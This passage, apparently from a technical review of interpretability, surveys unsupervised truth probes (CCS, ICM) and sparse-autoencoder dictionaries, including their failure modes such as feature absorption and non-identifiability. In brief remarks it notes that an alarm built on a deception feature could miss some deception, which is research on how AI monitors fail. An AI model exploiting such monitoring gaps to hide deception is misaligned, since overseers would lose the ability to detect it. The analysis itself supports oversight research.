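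None of these methods is entirely free of labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows where labels enter a method that finds a direction from the differences within pairs of true and false statements. Swapping the two statements in a pair turns the difference *d* into −*d* but leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so finding the direction requires knowing that one statement is true and the other false, but not which is which. Deciding which end of the direction means "true" takes one more bit, and measuring accuracy requires labeled statements. Writing the pairs in that paper also required knowing the facts, whereas Burns and colleagues could add "Yes" and "No" to questions they couldn't answer.

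### Simplicity, normalisation and prompts

One reply to Farquhar and colleagues is that linear probes can find only simple features, and truth may be one of the few simple features that satisfy the constraint. Burns had already suggested in a December 2022 essay that researchers could list the candidates and identify the right one. CCS sometimes worked with a single pair of texts, which supports his case. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Their experiments also show that linear probes can find random words and Alice's opinion, so simplicity alone isn't enough to identify truth.

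Laurito and colleagues instead tried to remove the distracting features. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which cancels truth but keeps the added word, grouped the pairs by these averages, and normalised each group separately. In the table above, normalising subtracts (0, 1, 3) from the Banana texts that propose "positive" and (0, 1, −3) from those that propose "negative", leaving only the truth coordinate. On film reviews with random words added, the method raised the accuracy of CCS with the Mistral-7B model from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of the principal component method from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe with labels reached 0.94.

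This is good evidence that the method can remove a distraction that divides the data into clear groups. Laurito and colleagues say it does not solve the problem of telling a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. They also tried to reproduce another 2023 result on three models and failed. In the original experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it did not give her opinion on the text to be classified. When that text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. The evidence that probes follow opinions is therefore stronger when the prompt states the character's opinion on the question itself.

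A better prompt can also make unsupervised probes more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues improved the probes' accuracy on Chinchilla by telling the model to interpret each question literally. The effect was less consistent in other models. They also needed the correct answers to tell which prompt worked best, and someone using the method in practice wouldn't have those answers.

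### Coherent labels from the model's outputs

A newer approach applies a similar idea to a model's outputs instead of its activations. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), introduced by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives a set of labels the score

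score = α × Σ log P(label of one example | that example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label when its prompt contains all the others, and α sets the sum's weight relative to contradictions. Suppose the claims are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests", and the reverse of each. One claim in each pair must be true, but logic alone can't determine which. Labelling honesty and cheating as the harmless options would avoid contradiction, but each label would make the other hard to predict. Labelling honesty and correct code as harmless scores best. ICM can also determine which label means "true", because the model has already learned how the word is used.

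The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. At each step it labels another example, or relabels an old one, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues reported that ICM came close to fine-tuning on correct labels: 77.0 per cent against 78.1 for judging solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9 against 92.0 on TruthfulQA. CCS scored 67.0 and 63.0, even though they used the answers to pick its best layer. The comparison does favour ICM in one way, because it retrains the model while CCS trains only a linear probe. ICM failed, as they had expected, when they secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, a rule that could not be derived from the model's concept of a good poem.

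In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 per cent of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions closed 83 to 100 per cent. Much of the gain from ICM may therefore come from making the task clear to the model, rather than from the particular score that ICM maximises.

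They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they labelled pairs of chatbot responses with the published code, accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the batch was complete. On TruthfulQA, they found that the rule for contradictions leaked information about the correct labels, because it used them to decide which answers had to agree. This leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule.

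Wen and colleagues argue that predicting labels from one another overcomes the objection to CCS. But a set of labels that follows Alice's opinion would also be consistent and easy to predict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the simplicity argument more precise. Choosing the most coherent behaviour is equivalent to choosing the one with the shortest description, if the pretrained model determines description length. This gives a reason to expect ICM to generalise well when the truth has the shortest description under the model, though on some questions a popular misconception may have a shorter one.

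### Tests on less convenient data

Most of these tests used data that suited the methods. Truth was the most prominent difference between examples, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, principal components and a method that reuses the model's predictions. They chose this last method over ICM because it needed much less compute and was about as accurate. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled examples, such as questions about which of two numbers is larger.

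Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. On a set of political claims, nearly all the methods predicted the speaker's political leaning better than whether the claim was correct, even with a prompt about correctness. This is the same failure as with Banana and Shed, but with features that occur in ordinary text.

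Unequal numbers of true and false examples cause a different problem. If every text proposing "positive" in the invented example were true, they would all have a truth reading of 1, and subtracting the average would remove that reading. As expected, CCS and principal components did worse on the mathematics problems when every training solution was correct, but surprisingly, they did as well as usual, or better, when every training solution was wrong.

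Imbalance matters most when the aim is to catch something rare. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99 or 100 per cent safe. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probe trained on comparing numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5, and no other method exceeded 0.75. In this case, labels for an unrelated easy task were more useful than unlabelled examples of the real task.

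The methods also gave answers about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics. A probe that has found the wrong feature can still give confident and consistent answers, so someone using these methods on questions that people can't answer might never notice a failure.

### More than one direction

Schouten and Bloem's method returns a list of directions that can give some indication of when CCS is unreliable. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the two members of a pair oppose each other along it. If the pairs differ mainly in truth, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. The eigenvalues were more similar in size where CCS was unreliable.

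One such dataset was COPA, in which the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an everyday event. CCS typically scored 55 per cent on it, and two eigenvalues stood out instead of one. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the strongest readings along the top direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70 per cent of the time.

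The researchers were looking for a truth direction and also found another direction, which they identified as sentiment by reading the examples afterwards. But they needed the correct answers to confirm that the other direction tracked truth. Canavan and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a single direction by combining the predictions of up to 256 principal components or random probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy labelled task. This helped with some of the distracting features but was not reliable.

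## Decomposing activations into a dictionary of features

The searches for a truth direction start from pairs of opposed statements, and whoever builds the pairs has already chosen the concept. Without pairs or labels, a researcher has only a large collection of activations from ordinary text or images. One way to look for structure is to group activations that lie close together.

### Grouping similar activations

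*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) did this for InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers ran a million images through it and kept one activation from a random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat page with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together, then laid a grid over the page and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce a similar activation. In the resulting atlas, animal heads give way to fur, then legs, then the ground. The researchers chose the layer, the images and the grid, and the atlas can show only what the images contain.

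An atlas can still reveal things that nobody was looking for. OpenAI, which worked on the method with researchers at Google, describes one that compares frying pans with woks. It showed that the network treated noodles as evidence of a wok, and adding noodles to the corner of an image made the network misclassify it 45 per cent of the time.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that produces a list of concepts for each class of image. ACE cuts 50 images of the class into segments of three sizes, runs every segment through the network and clusters the activations. It then scores each cluster by how often moving an image's activation towards the cluster makes the class more likely. For basketball, the top cluster contained players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training images the researchers checked, 48 contained a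 jersey.

They chose the class, the segment sizes, the layer and the number of clusters (25). They also discarded clusters whose segments came from only a few images. This rule removes noise, but it would also remove a rare concept that the network uses. Some of the remaining clusters looked like duplicates, such as those for wavy, calm and shiny sea.

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered the activations of about 210,000 words from news articles. They left out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. They chose 1,000 clusters after judging which sizes gave groups neither too broad nor too small. Annotators looked at 279 of the final layer's clusters and found 243 meaningful. The researchers acknowledge that BERT may also learn relations that people can't recognise, and some of the other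 36 clusters could reflect these.

Only 30 per cent of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, even though a cluster counted as a match if 90 per cent of its words had the same tag. For example, BERT separated decimals in percentages from decimals in sums of money, while the standard tags have one category for all numbers. Another cluster put "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "granny", including in sentences that didn't indicate anyone's sex.

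Clustering assigns each activation to one group, so it works poorly when an activation contains several features. In the toy layer, French prose lies at u = (1, 0), an English contract at v = (0.6, 0.8) and a French contract at u + v = (1.6, 0.8). If there are two clusters, centred on u and v, the French contract is at a distance of 1 from both centres. If there are three, the French contract gets its own cluster, and the clusters don't show that it shares a feature with each of the other two texts.

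### Writing an activation as a sum

The alternative is to describe each activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *b* is a constant vector, the *d*s are the directions in the dictionary and the *f*s are their strengths in this activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary matrix factorisation. If the rows of a matrix are the activations minus *b*, the task is to write it as a matrix of strengths multiplied by a matrix of directions. Principal component analysis is also a matrix factorisation, but its directions must be perpendicular.

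Under the superposition hypothesis, the dictionary must have more entries than the activation has numbers. Many combinations of entries can then produce the same activation, so the method needs a rule for choosing between them. The usual rule allows only non-negative strengths and minimizes their sum, the L1 norm.

The toy layer shows how this rule can find the right directions. On the original axes, the coefficients for the French contract sum to 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. Written as u + v, they sum to 1 + 1 = 2. The sum for the English contract is 1.4 on the axes and 1 when written as v, while the sum for French prose is 1 either way. Of all the two-entry dictionaries that can describe these texts exactly, the one containing u and v gives the smallest total.

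Finding the sparsest description of a high-dimensional activation is computationally very hard. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms but chose a simpler approximation, the sparse autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself could not access. A sparse autoencoder is structured much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as able to extract features as the network is.

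### The sparse autoencoder

The first part of a sparse autoencoder is an encoder, which computes the strengths:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, *c* contains one constant per entry, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second part is a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the strengths using the sum given earlier. Call the result x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average over all activations of

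loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + fₙ|dₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve a strength and double the direction's length, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues instead used directions of length one.

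In the toy layer, where x₁ and x₂ are the two neurons, an ideal encoder would compute x₁ − 0.75x₂ for French and 1.25x₂ for contract wording. This gives 1 and 1 for the French contract, and 0 and 1 for the English one. The encoder's weights for French, (1, −0.75), detect French without responding to contract wording. They point the same way as the best French probe, (0.8, −0.6), although this time there were no labels. The decoder's direction for French is u, which is what French adds to the activation.

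The L1 penalty also lowers the estimated strengths of features. If a single feature is active at strength *s* along a direction of length one, the loss for an estimate *f* is (s − f)² + λf. This is smallest when f = s − λ/2, or when f = 0 if *s* is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is estimated at 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 is estimated at 0.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by removing the penalty. Their TopK version keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs and sets the others to zero:

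f = TopK(W(x − b))

Its main loss is just the reconstruction error. At the same level of sparsity, it reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and the advantage grew with dictionary size.

The researcher now has to choose *k* instead of λ. In the toy layer, *k* = 2 is too large, because the original axes then reconstruct every activation as well as u and v do, so the loss favours neither pair. Gao and colleagues likewise note that reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the number of dimensions. With *k* = 1, a dictionary of u and v reconstructs French prose and English contracts perfectly but leaves a squared error of 0.64 on a French contract.

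### Merged, absorbed and split features

The toy dictionary is correct because French and contract wording occur separately as well as together. If they always occurred together, every non-zero activation would lie along u + v. A single unit-length direction could then describe the French contract with a penalty of 1.79, the length of (1.6, 0.8), instead of 2, so the dictionary would contain one merged entry for French contracts.

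Suppose instead that French occurs alone but contracts occur only in French. The activations are then u and u + v. A dictionary of u and v has a penalty of 1 on the first activation and 2 on the second, while a dictionary of u and the merged direction has penalties of 1 and 1.79. The second dictionary has the lower penalty, but its entry for French is inactive on French contracts because the merged entry already includes the French direction.

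*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this fault feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only alongside another. The paper first demonstrated it with four artificial features on perpendicular directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the entry for the more general feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the entry for the more specific one contained both directions.

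They found the same thing in an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. One entry seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but an entry for variants of the word "short" did. This second entry's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first entry's similarity, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "S" direction. Switching it off changed the model's preference for the right first letter far more than switching off any other entry did. After they removed the probe's direction from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

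Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by others, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption is hard to notice by reading examples, because the texts that activate an entry can all fit its description even when the entry fails to fire on other texts that also fit. An entry for deception might have similar gaps, in which case an alarm based on it would miss some deception.

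Making the dictionary larger creates a different problem, called feature composition: a large enough dictionary can reduce the penalty by giving common combinations their own entries. Even if French and contract wording occur independently, adding a third entry along u + v lowers the penalty for a French contract from 2 to 1.79. The same applies to other combinations, because the length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 reconstructs everything perfectly but reveals no structure. The method is therefore informative partly because the dictionary's size is limited.

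Larger dictionaries also split features. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 entries, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of the three fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit entry made further digits less likely, apparently because the tokeniser would already have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text.

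Splitting does less harm than absorption if researchers can find the parts. Chanin and colleagues found separate entries for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", which are easy to use together. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary summarises what a larger one would show in detail. But entries merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so the small and large dictionaries don't form a strict hierarchy.

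### From one layer to GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer. One of their clearest dictionary entries responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the entry fired. No single neuron responded similarly. The entry did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic entry fired instead. Chanin and colleagues later studied gaps of this kind.

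In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, each with fewer than 300 entries active on an average token. One entry in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and one in the smallest responded to popular tourist attractions. Many entries responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. They also found entries related to security flaws in code, sycophancy and deception, but warned that a model may represent lying without ever lying.

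Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. The table compares the four large dictionaries. Both groups counted an entry as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Still active (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
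| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 14.9 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary had more working entries than the largest one for Claude, though it was half the size. An entry is dead if its encoder output is zero on every input. Training cannot improve a dead entry, so it usually stays dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such entries to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues started each encoder as a transposed copy of its decoder, and added a second loss that trains dead entries to reconstruct the remaining error. Without these two measures, up to 90 per cent of entries died in their tests.

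The dictionaries also leave part of every activation unexplained. Those for Claude accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. On the usual scale, replacing the activation with zeros scores 0 per cent and leaving it unchanged scores 100 per cent. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary scored 79 per cent and the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 per cent.

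Replacing the whole residual stream with zeros is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison, so the nearly perfect second figure is weak evidence that the reconstruction is good. Gao and colleagues therefore also reported that, with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

Enlarging the dictionary may not remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their results much better if it levelled off above zero error as the dictionary grew. This may be because activations contain some unstructured noise, or some structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same *k*.

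### Matryoshka autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

Several later designs keep the sparse dictionary but change what it has to reconstruct. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses absorption by ordering the entries. The first few entries must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, as must a longer list that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions.

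Suppose contracts occur only in French and the first stage contains only the entry for French. If that entry does not fire on a French contract, the first stage reconstructs nothing and the squared error is 3.2. If it fires at strength 1, only v is left unreconstructed and the error is 1. This reduction of 2.2 easily outweighs the extra L1 penalty of 0.21λ for any ordinary value of λ, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss. The paper repeated Chanin and colleagues' artificial experiment with a more elaborate hierarchy, and the general entry stayed active in the Matryoshka version where it stopped firing in a standard autoencoder.

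This design makes reconstruction slightly less accurate, according to *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies it to recommendation data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the extra reconstructions take more computation, and that separate training runs may still produce different dictionary entries. The researcher must also choose the sizes of the stages.

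A transcoder reconstructs something other than its input. It reads the activation that enters a component, usually an MLP, and predicts the output *y* that the component produces:

loss = |y − ŷ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The encoder computes the strengths from the input, and the decoder builds ŷ from them. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the MLP's output describes what the output contains but not how the MLP computed it. In a transcoder, each entry connects a pattern in the input to a direction in the output, so researchers can trace a computation through it. However, a transcoder is trained only to match the MLP's output, and it may compute that output differently from the MLP.

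Crosscoders deal with repetition between layers. A feature that an early layer writes to the residual stream usually persists in later ones. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, describe how such features look like duplicates when researchers study each layer separately. A crosscoder reads the activations from several layers, computes one shared set of strengths, and reconstructs every layer from them:

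x̂(l) = b(l) + f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + … + fₙdₙ(l)

Each entry in a crosscoder's dictionary has its own direction *d*(*l*) in each layer *l*, and its penalty is its strength times the sum of those directions' lengths. If a feature for French first appeared in the toy layer's activations and persisted through the next layer, two autoencoders, one per layer, would each return an entry for it, while a crosscoder could return one entry with two directions. If a feature is absent from a layer, its direction there can shrink to zero, which shows where the feature begins and ends.

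### One code per activation

Some recent methods return to placing each activation in a single group, but learn the groups by reconstruction. Garg and colleagues argue that autoencoders spread a concept over several entries, so researchers must decide how many entries to combine and where to set a threshold. Their method, like *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, replaces each encoded activation with the nearest vector in a learned codebook. The loss penalizes both the reconstruction error and the distance between the encoded activations and the vectors that replace them.

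This needs much less memory than the hierarchical clustering that Dalvi and colleagues used, which compares every pair of activations. In tests reported in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens, while the codebook needed 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000. Standard K-means clustering needed 17.5 gigabytes for the same 500,000 tokens but was slightly faster than the codebook. The codebook also has a version of the dead-entry problem, so the method resets codes that have gone unused for some time.

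But the French contract in the toy example is still a problem, and the problem gets worse with more features. Twenty features that can each be present or absent have 1,048,576 combinations. A dictionary can describe them all with 20 entries, while a codebook needs a separate code for each combination or must ignore some of the differences between them.

Garg and colleagues' version reconstructs a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's codes, like a transcoder that spans several layers. Its decoder also receives the lower layer's encoded activations before quantisation. They intend this to keep low-level detail out of the codes, but it means that a good reconstruction doesn't show how much the codes themselves explain. When they tested how strongly the discovered directions affected a classifier, their method did best in some settings, but sparse autoencoders did better with BERT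 on two of three datasets.

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) find concepts without any training. They run each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and record only the sign of each number in the resulting activation. For a given token, they find others with similar patterns of signs, then group these neighbours by the coordinates where their signs differ. The neighbours of "France", for example, split into names for its capital and names of comparable countries. A group counts as a concept if its members share more signs than chance would predict, and they merge groups that overlap by at least 90 per cent.

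This gave between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts per catalogue, depending on the model and on whether the signs came from the starting vectors or a later layer. Even the smallest count, for Mistral 7B, is larger than that model's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Nalagatla and colleagues report almost no redundancy, but they measure it as the average overlap between groups. Most pairs of small groups don't overlap, so the average would be close to zero even if every group had several near-copies. A stricter merging threshold would change the count, just as a different dictionary size changes the number of entries in an autoencoder.

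They also report that the signs distinguish each group's members from random tokens almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.986. This is weak evidence that the groups are meaningful, since they used the same signs to form the groups. Better evidence comes from running text, where sign patterns taken from isolated tokens detected the same concepts with an average AUROC between 0.82 and 0.96. Still, the catalogues are built from single tokens, so they might well contain a group of legal terms but would not contain a property that emerges only over a whole passage, such as an argument that contradicts itself.

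## Whether discovered features belong to the network or to the method

Discovered features that change with the size of the dictionary or the rule for merging groups may describe the network, or they may mainly reflect the choices of the people who fitted them. More data won't always resolve this, because very different sets of features can fit the same activations equally well.

### Different factors, identical data

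Take the toy layer again, with French along u = (1, 0) and contract wording along v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose for the moment that their strengths, *a* and *b*, are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(a, b) = exp(−(a² + b²)/2) / 2π

This depends only on the distance of (a, b) from the origin, so rotating the pair leaves the distribution unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees gives two new strengths,

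g = (a + b)/√2 and h = (b − a)/√2

which are also independent standard normals. Every activation then has two equally exact descriptions:

x = au + bv = g(u + v)/√2 + h(v − u)/√2

One description has a feature for French and a feature for contracts, while another has a feature for the two together and a feature for the difference between them. Both predict exactly the same distribution of activations, as does every other rotation of these features, so no amount of data could distinguish among them.

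Locatello and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates depends on only one underlying factor. They proved that for any two or more independent factors, *z*, whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which f(z) has the same distribution as *z*, although each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of *z* almost everywhere. A representation that is disentangled with respect to *z* is therefore entangled with respect to f(z), and it is impossible to tell from the data which set of factors produced them.

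The proof extends the rotation to other distributions. It converts each factor to its percentile and then to the matching standard normal value, rotates the normal values, and reverses the two conversions. For example, if two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.9 and 0.5, their normal values are 1.28 and 0. The rotation changes these to 0.91 and −0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.18. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the originals.

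The theorem rules out any method that would recover the true factors from every possible kind of data. It doesn't rule out success on data with helpful structure if the method's assumptions match that structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the true factors. But Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and could not identify the well-disentangled ones without labels.

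A sparse autoencoder relies on a much stronger assumption than the theorem, because it treats an activation as a linear sum. If the factors in that sum are independent, the answer is ambiguous when more than one of them is normally distributed. Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, is based on this result. The strengths of sparse features are far from normal, since they are zero most of the time. But features in text are rarely independent (legal texts, for instance, contain more formal language than other texts), so autoencoders rely on sparsity instead.

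### When sparsity is enough

In the earlier case, where strengths are either 0 or 1, French prose needs one feature in the original description but two in the rotated one, with strengths of 0.71 and −0.71. An English contract also needs one feature originally and two after rotation. A French contract needs two features in the original description but only one in the rotated one.

If each feature occurs independently in a share *p* of texts, the average number of active features per text is 2p in the original description and 4p − 3p² in the rotated one. A rule that minimizes this average therefore selects French and contracts when p is below 2/3 and the rotated pair when p is above 2/3. For example, the averages are 0.2 and 0.37 at p = 0.1, and 1.8 and 1.17 at p = 0.9.

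Sparsity can make the dictionary of features unique, but only if the network's features really are sparse. In 2006, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved that a dictionary with more entries than dimensions is unique, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if three conditions hold. Every data point must be an exact sum of at most *k* entries, no 2*k* entries can be linearly dependent, and the data must include enough examples of every combination of *k* entries.

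Language models don't come close to meeting the last condition. A dictionary of 131,072 entries has about 8.6 billion pairs, and a typical activation uses many more than two entries. Later theorems need fewer examples, but they still apply only if the data follow the sparse model. Real activations are reconstructed with some error, and training usually minimises the sum of the entries' strengths instead of the number of active entries. This is one reason autoencoders absorb general features into specific ones, even when the sparsest dictionary would keep them separate.

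### The geometry that each design assumes

An encoder's equation also limits what its entries can detect. An entry in a ReLU autoencoder fires when w · x + c is greater than zero, so it fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that the activations for informal, moderately formal and very formal texts lie in that order along a line, and that the network treats moderately formal texts as a separate category. If w · x + c is positive in the middle of a line segment, it must also be positive at one end or the other, so no single entry can fire on moderately formal texts alone.

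A TopK autoencoder has a different limitation. If its constant vector is zero, doubling an activation doubles all the encoder's outputs, so the same *k* entries remain the largest. Which entries are active therefore depends on the activation's direction but not on its length. The autoencoder also uses the same number of entries for every input, however many features the input contains.

*Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), develops this point for several autoencoder designs. It shows that each encoder can be written as a projection onto a particular set, and that this set determines which arrangements of concepts the autoencoder can recover. Some real concepts may need more dimensions than others, and some may not be separable from the rest by a flat boundary. The usual autoencoders failed to recover concepts with these properties in both artificial data and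 real activations.

They also designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose entries respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. Such an entry can fire on the middle of the line without firing at either end, and the number of active entries can vary. SpaDE recovered concepts that the other designs missed. But it also assumes a geometry, so switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others.

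Some features don't fit on a single direction at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need several dimensions at once. A two-dimensional feature counts only if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Their best-known example is a circle on which a language model arranges the days of the week. Numbering the days from 0 to 6, an ideal version would place day *n* at

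(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

When the days of the week are represented as points on a circle, the two coordinates of each point aren't independent, because the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. Moving two days ahead is a rotation of about 103 degrees, which is easy to describe in the plane but not along either axis alone. A sparse dictionary could give each day its own entry and reconstruct all seven perfectly, but the entries wouldn't show that the days form a circle.

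Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping similar entries in sparse autoencoders and examining the activations that each group reconstructed. They then changed activations within the circular subspaces while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions about which day or month comes a given time after another. The effects on the answers indicated that the models used the circles for this arithmetic. The autoencoders had therefore found something real, but had split each circle across several entries that the researchers had to group together.

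### Dictionaries from different seeds and sizes

If a dictionary lists the features a network uses, fitting it again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by fitting autoencoders to the same activations and changing only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 131,000-entry dictionaries shared only about 30 per cent of their entries.

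That is much more than chance would produce. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. The shared entries must therefore reflect something in the activations. The others are harder to judge. They could be real features that one run found and another missed, since even a large dictionary may have room for only some of them, or they could be different ways of dividing up the same activity, as with the rotated pairs.

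The overlap also depended on the autoencoder's design, with ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty more consistent between seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. One reason may be that different dictionaries can have the same TopK loss when *k* is too large, as in the toy layer. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is better thought of as a useful way to divide up activations than as a complete list of the features a model uses. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct either, because every run could make the same mistake. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss in every run.

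Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to find out whether a large enough dictionary would contain a complete set of features that can't be broken down any further. In one test, called stitching, they inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others increased it because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already represented, and they had to replace existing entries instead of being added alongside them.

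In a second test, the researchers looked for parts within the entries themselves by training one autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the decoder directions of another. An entry for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. In GPT-2, a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries accounted for about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary.

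Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features, while larger ones contain entries that combine simpler ones. This doesn't show that the simpler parts are the correct units, because the meta-SAE is also built to find sparse sums and so relies on the same assumptions as the method being tested. A network might well use a single Einstein feature in some computations and a more general "famous scientist" feature in others. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, since no size they tested gave a definitive list of features.

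### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers have also fitted sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any features the autoencoder returns must come from the input text, the architecture or the method. Across a range of Pythia language models, autoencoders often got similar reconstruction and interpretability scores on the random and trained versions.

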